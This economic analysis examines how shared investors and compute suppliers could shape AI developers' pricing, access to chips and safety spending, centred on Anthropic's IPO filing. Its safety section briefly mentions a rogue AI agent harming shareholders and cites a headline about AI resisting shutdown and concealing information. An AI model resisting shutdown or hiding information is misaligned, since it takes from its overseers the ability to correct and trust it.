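There is no public evidence that a lender has steered an AI developer's prices, computing or safety spending. The clearest use of lenders' power so far was over interest rates. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Upgraded By DA Davidson After Anthropic IPO Filing*, some lenders considered leaving the $63 billion deal because the returns seemed too low for the risk, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, agreed to higher rates to keep them. Saidi and Streitz's theory implies that lenders wanting to soften competition would offer cheaper loans, though a single negotiation is not enough to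 test it.

Anthropic also looks far from the kind of breach Chava and Roberts studied. At the end of September, before its IPO, it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit. That was about twice the $70.7 billion it had to pay over the following year under its purchase commitments and leases. But those contracts total $900.9 billion and run as far as 2045, so its lenders could gain much more influence if revenue stopped growing.

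## Whether shared investors could affect prices

Lenders and shareholders both depend on what a developer's customers pay. But developers charge in several ways, and investors do not all care about the same price.

### How developers charge

Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, a short piece of text or code that the model reads or writes. Developers publish one rate per million input tokens and a higher rate per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 and $40, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $8 + 0.2 × $40 = $16. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from these usage charges.

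Individuals can pay a monthly fee instead. Claude's plans cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, each with usage limits, according to Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026). A developer can raise the effective price of a subscription by tightening those limits without changing the fee.

Customers can also buy Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud company collects the payment, deducts a fee and sends Anthropic the rest. Financial Express reports that marketplace sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The share for the first nine months of 2026 was about 44%, which implies a drop to roughly 40% in the third quarter.

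A fund with shares in two developers cares most about the margin each one earns. A cloud company also cares about its resale fee, and a chip supplier may prefer low prices because they increase usage.

### What the cloud companies keep

Anthropic's filing gives only a rough idea of the resale fees. Its payments to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Marketplace sales were about $7.8 billion in the same period, so the payments equalled about 35 cents per dollar of sales. The cloud companies' cut may be lower because other partners received some of the money. Reuters put Amazon's and Google's cut at roughly 16 cents in 2025.

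Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue from product sales, including those through rival clouds, according to a person familiar with the terms cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The payments run until 2030, up to a cap. The Irish Times' source expected an annual cap, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* relays a report of a $38 billion cap on total payments. Microsoft's filing shows $24.1 billion of revenue from its OpenAI agreements in the year to June 2026, according to 陆's *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (2026). That figure combines the revenue share with OpenAI's spending on cloud services.

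A revenue share can raise prices without any pressure from the investor, because it works like a sales tax. Suppose a product costs 15 cents to serve for each dollar of sales. A developer that gives up 20% of its revenue will set its price as if the cost were 15 / 0.8 = 18.75 cents. The effect is small here because serving costs are low. It would disappear if OpenAI were certain to reach $38 billion in total payments (20% of $190 billion in sales), because an extra sale would then only bring forward a payment it had to make anyway.

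### Pressure for higher margins

An investor in two developers could press both to earn more on each sale. If both agreed to raise prices, customers would have less reason to switch between them. The plan would fail if either developer refused or if enough customers went to a third company.

At Anthropic, the largest shared investors have no votes to back up such a request, and most venture funds own too little to insist on it. Listing may still increase the pressure for profit. The research firm Forrester expects public investors' demands to affect Anthropic's prices (*Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*). However, investors who own only Anthropic shares may also want higher profits, so a price rise after the listing would not be evidence that shared ownership caused it.

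### Passing on price plans

An investor could learn that one developer plans a price cut and tell another. The second developer could then prepare to match it on the same day. If both came to expect this, neither would gain many customers by cutting prices, and they might stop cutting them. The investor would need access to one developer's plans and a contact at the other, but not voting rights. Passing on such plans can break competition law.

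Advance notice could also lower prices, if the second developer used it to cut its own prices first. List prices become public as soon as they take effect, so the valuable secrets are future changes and the discounts that large customers negotiate. Anthropic states in its filing that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". That access gives them the means to pass pricing information to another developer, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

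### Setting the terms of resale

A cloud company that sells several developers' models can charge one developer a higher fee or display its models less prominently. That developer then has to raise its marketplace price, accept a lower margin or persuade customers to buy directly. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies could offer Claude on worse terms, including price, than their own models.

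A cloud company can steer customers toward its own AI models without owning shares in a competing developer, and owning shares makes doing so less attractive. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Google's cloud. Google keeps a $16 fee and Anthropic spends $15 on serving the customer, which leaves Anthropic with $69. Google's 13.7% stake entitles it to about $9 of that, so it earns $25 in all. If the customer spent the same $100 on Gemini, with the same serving cost, Google would earn $85. Google therefore earns $60 more by selling Gemini, compared with $69 more if it had no stake. These figures leave out what Google earns by renting chips to Anthropic.

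Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has been able to resell both companies' models since Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's in April 2026. It could decline to fund discounts that would only move customers from one company to the other. But a reseller has limited power to keep prices high when customers can buy the same model directly or from another cloud.

### A rival that softens its own prices

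Google can act on its stake in Anthropic simply by charging more for Gemini. In the earlier pricing example, a stake of that size raised the investing company's price by 3.7%.

A supply contract can have a similar effect. Jing, who worked on the FTC's study of cloud partnerships, argues that SpaceX may avoid competing hard with Anthropic because it earns so much from renting Anthropic computing power. The contract is worth up to $120.5 billion. But if Anthropic owes a fixed monthly amount, SpaceX gains nothing immediately when a customer leaves Grok for Claude. It would still want to keep Anthropic as a client, since either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Google's contract with Anthropic has a minimum payment of at least $114.5 billion, so Google also earns more from an extra Claude customer only if Anthropic's spending exceeds the minimum.

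### List prices in 2026

The table gives the cost of a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, the mix Libnanews uses for its comparison. The calculations use list prices from Libnanews, TecAdmin and Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

| Model line | Earlier price | Later price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Sol | $11.00 (GPT-5.6, June) | $4.00 (GPT-6.2, November) | −64% |
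| OpenAI Luna | $2.20 (GPT-5.6, June) | $0.20 (GPT-6, November) | −91% |
| Claude Opus | $10.00 (Opus 5, July) | $8.00 (Opus 5.5, November) | −20% |
| Claude Fable | $20.00 (Fable 5.1) | $16.00 (Fable 5.2, November) | −20% |
| Claude Sonnet | $4.00 (Sonnet 5, June) | $4.00 (Sonnet 5.5, November) | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 (November) | $8.00 (from December) | +100%, announced at launch |

Model names are an imperfect guide to which products are comparable. Sol was OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model in June, but by November the company sold a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for $16. A customer who always bought OpenAI's best model therefore paid 45% more per token in November than in June, but for a much better model.

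OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, eight days after Anthropic set the same prices for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon (at its introductory price) all cost $2 and $10. Identical prices can result from competition as well as coordination, because companies that compete for the same customers also match each other's published prices, which they can see without an investor's help.

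Google's prices offer little evidence that its stake in Anthropic has made it compete less hard. Even after a price increase, Gemini 4 Carbon costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, and it scored higher on one of the tests in Anthropic's own comparison. Google might have charged even less without the stake, but a list of prices can't show whether it would have.

SpaceX also cut prices in July, as did Meta and OpenAI, according to クラウド Watch's *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に？* (2026). The headline suggests that customers may still have ended up paying more.

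### Price per task and margin

A customer's bill depends on how many tokens a model uses and the price of each token. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The list price fell by only 20%, so the new model must have used about a quarter fewer tokens per task. A model that uses more tokens per task could raise the bill even if the list price stayed the same.

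The developer's margin can move in yet another direction. Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents. Neither figure deducts the cost of training new models. Anthropic has attributed its later price cuts partly to greater efficiency and described them as "preserving our margins".

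Margins are also hard to compare between developers. Anthropic counts the full amount a cloud customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's fee as an expense. OpenAI has counted only its own cut of sales through Microsoft's cloud, roughly 20 cents per dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

### Why price trends don't settle the question

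The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen steeply for years. According to a Stanford estimate cited by Libnanews, a million tokens from a model that scores about 65% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. The research group MIT FutureTech found a narrower range of 5 to 10 in *The Price of Progress* (2025). After trying to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a factor of about 3 a year to more efficient algorithms.

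Prices can fall this fast even if shared investors keep them too high. Suppose the cost of a task drops from 50 cents to 10 cents, and competition would have cut its price from 60 cents to 12 cents. If softer competition leaves the price at 15 cents, customers see a 75% cut but still pay 25% more than they would have. A smaller effect would be hard to notice, because when prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a 3.7% increase offsets only six to eight days of the decline.

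Higher prices would not prove that investors had interfered either. Anthropic has told investors that demand consistently exceeds its available compute, and a company that can't serve everyone has good reason to charge more. A compute shortage can also reduce margins. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter of 2026 to 15% in the third, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The company spent $5 billion that quarter on short-term compute, which costs far more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

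The possible explanations differ more clearly in what they predict after an investor in one developer buys into a second.

| Explanation | Prices at the two developers | Their margins | Prices elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership softens competition | Higher than costs and quality would suggest | Rise | Rise somewhat in response |
| Costs are falling | Fall | Change little | Fall as well |
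| Compute is scarce | Rise, or fall more slowly | Rise, unless extra compute is expensive | Rise too, until new capacity arrives |
| Investors want growth | Fall | Shrink | Fall in response |

Each route would also produce a different pattern in prices. Leaked plans would make it easier for rivals to match price changes at once. A cross-holding would mainly affect the rival that owns the shares. Unfair resale terms would make a model's price on one cloud differ from its price elsewhere.

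Amazon, already a large investor in Anthropic, announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. Over the following nine months, both developers cut several prices sharply. These cuts are evidence against a large, immediate weakening of competition. A small effect is still possible, because costs were falling at the same time and Google and Microsoft also had stakes in one or both companies.

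### The case that competition is fierce

Jing notes that the economist Jason Furman has called the market for language models "fiercely competitive". Martindale (2026), in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, attributes falling token prices to competition between models. OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna supports this view. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have offered worse value than V4 Pro from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An American investor can't protect its companies' margins by reducing competition between them if customers can switch to a cheap model from a company it hasn't invested in.

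Cheap models seem to put the most pressure on products like Luna and less on Fable and Astra, so investors would have more room to affect prices at the top of the range. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* argues that almost nobody needs the expensive frontier models, but that is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $17 billion of third-quarter revenue.

In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) defends the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Cloud companies supply money and computing power that independent developers would struggle to find elsewhere, and most developers work with several of them. On this view, the investments create competitors that help keep prices down. Jing replies that the same ties can weaken those competitors' incentives to compete. They can both be right, since an investment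 may make a market more competitive than it would have been without the developer, but less competitive than if the developer had raised the money from unconnected investors.

### Growth before margin

Many investors may currently prefer low prices because they expect a larger developer to be worth more later. Google's option to tie funding to revenue targets rewards sales regardless of margin. Microsoft's revenue share also grows with OpenAI's sales, up to the cap.

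The developers' own contracts also encourage lower prices. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its payments for computing power continue. Leaving paid-for capacity idle saves nothing, so Anthropic gains from any sale that covers the small remaining cost of serving the customer. It therefore has a strong reason to cut prices if new data centres open faster than demand grows.

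An investor in two competing developers could have less reason to welcome price cuts as growth slows, because a price cut mostly takes customers from a rival when fewer new ones are arriving. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by about 140% in the quarter before, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

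## Whether shared investors could affect who gets compute

Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, so lower prices would have brought it few extra sales without more chips. When compute is that scarce, a supplier's choice of customers can matter as much to a developer as the developer's own prices. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's filing that serving customers accounts for less than a third of the company's compute spending. Most of the rest goes into training and research, so a shortage also delays the next model.

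A developer that loses its place in the queue can't quickly replace the lost capacity. Anthropic, for example, buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It can rent more at short notice, but expensive short-term compute helped push its compute spending from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A supplier could therefore harm a developer by delivering six months late, even without refusing to sell to it.

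### When a stake changes the supplier's choice

Suppose a supplier has one batch of chips left and two developers want it. The supplier owns part of developer A and none of developer B. It gains by favouring A if

stake in A × A's added profit > extra margin that B offers.

A's added profit is what A earns from the chips after paying for them. The extra margin is how much more the supplier would make by selling them to B instead.

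If the chips would add $10 million to A's profit, a supplier with a 3% stake in A gains an additional $0.3 million by selling to A. B can still get the chips by outbidding A by a little more than that. If the supplier's stake were 13.7%, the size of Google's in Anthropic, B would have to outbid A by more than $1.37 million.

Small stakes matter more when suppliers don't sell to the highest bidder. If a supplier charges everyone the same price and keeps a waiting list, it earns no more by selling to B than to A, so any stake in A gives it a reason to serve A first.

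If the supplier also owns part of B, it has to subtract its share of what B would have earned from the chips. The table assumes the chips would add $10 million to either developer's profit. In the last column, the developer that gets the chips also takes $4 million of profit from the other.

| Stake in A | Stake in B | Extra margin B must offer | The same, if the winner takes $4 million from the loser |
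|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | $0.30 million | $0.42 million |
| 13.7% | None | $1.37 million | $1.92 million |
| 3% | 3% | None | None |
| 13.7% | 3% | $1.07 million | $1.50 million |

A supplier with equal stakes in both has no reason to favour either, so it sells to whichever pays more. But it still has a reason to disfavour a third developer, C, in which it owns nothing. If C would use the chips to take $4 million of profit from each of the others, a supplier with 3% of both would lose $0.24 million by selling to C. So as suppliers invest in more of the leading developers, the companies most at risk are the ones they haven't invested in. Jing worries about non-profit and open-source groups such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI.

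A supplier that builds its own models has a much stronger reason to favour those models than to favour a developer it has invested in. If Google could earn $10 million by using the chips for Gemini, it would want a margin of at least $10 million to rent them to an unconnected developer. For Anthropic, that minimum falls to $8.63 million, because Google gets $1.37 million back through its shares. The stake makes Google more willing to supply Anthropic, but still far less willing than a chip maker with no models of its own would be.

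### What the developers have promised to buy

Anthropic will get most of its compute from companies that own part of it or compete with it, under contracts that grew between the confidential draft of its prospectus and the public versions. The earlier amounts below are from CoinGape's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay SpaceX Up to $84.5 Billion for Compute*. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the later amounts for the three cloud companies, from the amendment of 2 November.

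| Supplier | Confidential draft | Public filing | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | At least $110.0 billion | Runs to April 2036; Anthropic pays any shortfall and can leave only after a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | About $31.4 billion | At least $44.9 billion | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it uses less |
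| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs into 2029; after an initial period, either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

The $114.5 billion minimum for Google in the discussion of prices is apparently an older figure. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* gives the terms of the Amazon contract. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the Google and Microsoft contracts are also mostly non-cancellable unless the supplier fails to correct a serious breach. But Anthropic pays only as the capacity arrives, so a cloud company that held back chips to help one of Anthropic's competitors would also delay its own revenue.

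Press totals for all of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that Reuters took the lowest figure from the confidential draft, while MarketWatch added firm commitments and potential spending to get $807 billion. Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. Neither total includes the $150–175 billion it may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up about 31% of the 2 November total.

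OpenAI has also promised to buy computing from its investors. In October 2025 it committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, about twice Anthropic's minimum with Google. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. The two companies added $100 billion over eight years in February 2026, when Amazon announced its $50 billion investment in OpenAI.

OpenAI's deal with AMD lets the developer take a stake in the supplier, rather than the reverse. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as OpenAI installs AMD's chips. OpenAI therefore gains if AMD does well, which gives it a reason to keep buying from AMD.

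### When invested money returns as purchases

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a developer and the developer spends the money on the supplier's products. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Azure buys chips from Nvidia, so some of Anthropic's payments to Microsoft end up at Nvidia.

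Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to make. The chip maker gets its cash back as sales and ends up with $10 billion of shares for $4 billion of chips. If the developer would have bought the same chips with someone else's money, the investment changes who owns the developer but not who gets compute. If it couldn't have raised the money elsewhere, the investment moves chips to a developer that would otherwise have gone without them.

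Jing argues that these deals shut out smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which may offer equally good service but can't invest billions in a customer. Jing also says that OpenAI threatened antitrust action because of cloud investors' spending requirements, which the FTC staff study documented. This is good evidence that an investor can influence where a developer buys compute, and that the developer may resent it.

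Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic cover only a small part of what it has committed to buy from them. Amazon had invested $13 billion by October 2026, about an eighth of the minimum Anthropic must spend with it. Google's two $10 billion investments in 2026 equal about a sixth of the minimum Anthropic must spend there. Anthropic also relies less on investors to pay its current bills than it used to. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of its revenue a year later.

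OpenAI relied on investors much more in 2025. It had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts described by capefearadvisors. Investors' money had to cover most of the gap. Microsoft and SoftBank were also customers and together provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

If the developer's customers stop paying, a supplier in such a deal loses sales at the same time as its shares in the developer lose value. It then has an even stronger reason to keep supplying that developer, perhaps ahead of a financially healthier one.

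### Nvidia

Nvidia sells the most widely used AI chips and has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and CoreWeave. In September 2025 it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, for roughly 3.5% of the company.

With about 3.5% of OpenAI and 0.9% of Anthropic, Nvidia would gain $350,000 through its shares if a batch of chips added $10 million to OpenAI's profit, and $90,000 if it added the same to Anthropic's. Nvidia keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of chip sales after production costs, so it would lose far more by giving up a sale than it could gain from that $260,000 difference. The stakes could still affect who gets chips first when Nvidia can sell everything it makes.

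Nvidia told Reuters in September 2025 that its investments would not affect supply and that every customer would remain a priority, whether or not Nvidia held a stake in it. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. Outsiders can't check these statements because Nvidia doesn't publish who ordered what or how long each customer waited. The readiness rule also leaves room for judgment, and it helps developers whose investors have already paid for buildings and power.

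Jing finds no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured the companies it part-owns, but she argues that the company's duty to its shareholders would require it to do so. This overstates the duty, because directors have wide discretion over how to serve shareholders, and a customer that felt cheated could order more chips from Google, Amazon or AMD.

Even if Nvidia clearly favoured some customers, it would be hard to attribute that to the shares it owns in them. Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's, so Nvidia has a reason to favour customers that don't, including cloud companies like CoreWeave, whether or not it owns shares in them.

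The cloud companies' contracts provide some evidence against simple favouritism. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and far less of Anthropic, yet the minimum Anthropic must pay Microsoft rose by $13.5 billion between the two versions of Anthropic's filing. Amazon built its Rainier data-centre campus for Anthropic, but Anthropic is paying at least $110 billion, which would explain the campus even if Amazon held no stake. The contracts don't show whether other developers asked for compute and were turned away.

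### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX sells compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor, but has no reported stake in it. This makes SpaceX a useful comparison with shared investors, because it shows how a supplier behaves without the influence of shares in its customer. SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Elon Musk controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each.

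Accounts of the deal conflict, partly because the two companies kept changing it.

| Date in 2026 | Who described it | Payment | How either side could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated |
| 20 May | SpaceX, first public filing | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk, on X | Not stated | A 180-day lease, then 90 days' notice |
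| 1 June | SpaceX, amended filing | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | On 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic, public filing | Up to $120.5 billion; about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | On 90 days' notice after January or March 2027, depending on the contract |

Jing dates the agreement to April, but it is dated May in both companies' filings. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage from SpaceX's first filing, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the later versions. The reported figures of $45 billion, $84.5 billion and $120.5 billion are for successive versions of the deal. At $1.25 billion a month for about three years, the original terms came to between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion.

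Musk's 180-day figure matches the June filing if he meant the earliest possible exit, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. But his full wording, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, puts the notice period after the 180 days, so the earliest exit would come after about nine months. The filing is more reliable because SpaceX is legally responsible for its accuracy.

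Under the October terms, Infobae calculates that the contracts could end as early as late April and late June 2027, while Cape Fear Advisors calculates early April and the end of May. Anthropic names only the months in which the initial periods end, and the two calculations start from different days. Anthropic's 10 November amendment kept these terms. If either side gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would owe at most about $22 billion from December onwards, far less than the headline $120.5 billion.

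The 90-day notice period gives SpaceX considerable leverage, because Anthropic normally allows 12 to 18 months for buying capacity. At full capacity, Anthropic will pay SpaceX almost as much each month as it spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter. Musk said in November that he would end the contracts if he thought Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. Since he would decide what met that description, he could apply the threat to a decision about safety as easily as to one about price.

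Anthropic also has leverage over SpaceX. A customer that SpaceX calls "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion (IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily find other users for the capacity. That was more plausible at $1.25 billion a month than at $3.1 billion, although a continued shortage would make other users easier to find.

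Neither side had given notice by the time Anthropic listed. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic would leave by mid-2027, while Musk said Anthropic had told him it would probably want another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, so Cape Fear Advisors assumes it would drop SpaceX first.

### What a supplier learns about its customer

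Jing argues that a compute supplier necessarily sees how much capacity a customer uses, when it trains models, how it designs them and what it is researching. The supplier probably does see capacity use and training times. A data-centre operator can measure power use, and a sudden rise across thousands of chips may reveal a large training run. The operator would normally need access to the customer's software or data to learn a model's design, and contracts and technical controls can restrict that access.

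A supplier that receives an order for 2028 learns roughly how fast the developer expects to grow, even before any chips are switched on. Musk's remark about 10 gigawatts is a rare public example, because he told a conference audience what a competitor had told him about its future demand. The remark doesn't show that SpaceX used the information to improve Grok or that Anthropic objected.

Anthropic can limit what any one supplier learns by spreading its work among several. It has built software that distributes tasks across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. However, a few large training runs may reveal more than millions of small customer requests, so how Anthropic divides the work matters as much as the number of suppliers.

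### Competing less hard with a customer

Although SpaceX might avoid hurting Anthropic in order to keep its largest customer, it doesn't appear to have stopped competing. It cut Grok's prices in July, two months after the deal began, and was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it rents compute to Anthropic.

Renting out chips can still weaken SpaceX as a competitor, even if it doesn't intend this. By June it had promised Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips that it could have used for its own models. If those chips would have stood idle, the deal increased the compute available to developers without taking any from Grok. If SpaceX would have used them to train Grok, it chose rental income over a stronger product. Musk has said that SpaceX wanted short contracts because it might need the compute back, which suggests that it had spare capacity in May but didn't expect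 to keep it.

Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gets back part of any sale it loses to Anthropic. SpaceX has no such stake but still decided to supply its rival, which shows that rent alone can be enough to persuade a competitor to share scarce compute.

### More capacity and more suppliers

Defenders of these investments argue that they help increase the supply of compute as well as affecting who gets it. A supplier with a stake can lend against future capacity, build a data center campus for one customer or wait longer for payment. Other developers lose nothing if the chips and power would not otherwise have existed.

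An investor that pays for more of one developer's chips may leave fewer for the others. TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and it can't expand its most advanced factories quickly. This effect is more likely over the next few months than over several years, because TSMC could add capacity by then.

The choice of suppliers has also widened. Anthropic already has contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* says it has also agreed to buy $1.8 billion of computing from Akamai, and it has a reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases chips itself and other companies provide the buildings and power. UA.News describes this as a way to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it.

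Many of these alternatives are still uncertain. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining funding, buildings or permits. Lambda, a smaller cloud company, must secure the lease on a facility or $34.9 billion of its contract ends. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion to fall due by September 2027, so most of this capacity would arrive too late to replace a large supplier that left that spring.

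Anthropic Direct doesn't end Anthropic's dependence on Google either, because its largest leases are for Google's TPUs. Anthropic gains more control over the buildings and the timing of its orders, but it still needs chips designed by Google, which owns 13.7% of Anthropic and wants chips for Gemini.

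## Whether shared investors could raise or lower safety spending

Safety spending includes the staff, money and compute that go into testing, securing and aligning models (getting them to act as intended), and the revenue a developer gives up when it delays or restricts a model. Compute used for safety research can't serve customers or train the next model, so developers give up more by using it this way when chips are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but finds that most risk management is still voluntary. Developers can therefore choose how much to spend, and a shared investor could want them to spend more or less.

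### How one developer's safety affects its rivals

Suppose that s units of safety cost a developer s²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Each unit brings the developer a benefit b, such as fewer lawsuits. It also brings its rivals a benefit e, because an accident at one company can lead to stricter rules for all of them. But it costs the rivals d in lost sales if customers switch to the safer product. A developer that puts a profit weight of λ on its rivals chooses s to maximise

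bs + λ(e − d)s − s²/2.

One more unit costs about s and is worth b + λ(e − d), so the developer adds safety until

s = b + λ(e − d).

Without shared owners, λ is zero and the developer chooses s = b. A shared owner raises s if e is larger than d and lowers it if d is larger. The table uses invented values of b = 1, λ = 0.2 and e = 0.6.

| Safety measure | Sales taken from rivals (d) | Safety chosen (s) | Effect of shared ownership |
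|---|---|---|---|
| Research that prevents accidents but wins no customers | 0 | 1.12 | +12% |
| A more reliable product that wins customers | 0.8 | 0.96 | −4% |
| A delay that sends customers to rivals | −0.8 | 1.28 | +28% |

For a delay, d is negative because rivals gain sales. An investor in several developers minds a delay at one of them less than that developer's other shareholders do, since some of the lost customers go to another company it has invested in. It therefore has less reason to pay for reliability that mainly moves customers from one of its companies to another.

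Investors already discuss several of these effects. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists ways a rogue AI agent could harm Anthropic's shareholders: legal liability, lost trust among business customers, higher security costs, slower launches and tighter regulation. Most of these harms fall on Anthropic itself and belong in b, but tighter regulation would affect its rivals too. Anthropic also told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*.

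For Gemini, Google's weight of 0.137 on Anthropic's profit would lead it to choose 1.08 in the first row and 0.97 in the second.

The rule leaves out harm to people outside the industry, except where courts or regulators make the developer pay for it. This omission is serious because AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Anthropic warns in the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If each unit of safety also spared outsiders harm worth 5, then with d = 0 the best level for everyone would be 1 + 0.6 + 5 = 6.6. Even a complete merger of the developers would produce only 1.6. Shared ownership could therefore raise safety spending and still leave it far too low.

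### Races, shared research and supply chains

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. More safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. An enmity of 1 means the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

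Suppose the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader's safety level is 0.2 divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. The risk of disaster is 80% with an enmity of 1, 75% with an enmity of 0.8, and zero with an enmity of 0.2 or less.

A profit weight of λ works like an enmity of 1 − λ, because the losing team's owners get part of the winner's payoff. So in this model, shared investors make a race safer. But Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, so an investor that passed technical information between developers could undo some of the benefit. A founder who thinks a rival would misuse the technology also has high enmity, regardless of what the shareholders own.

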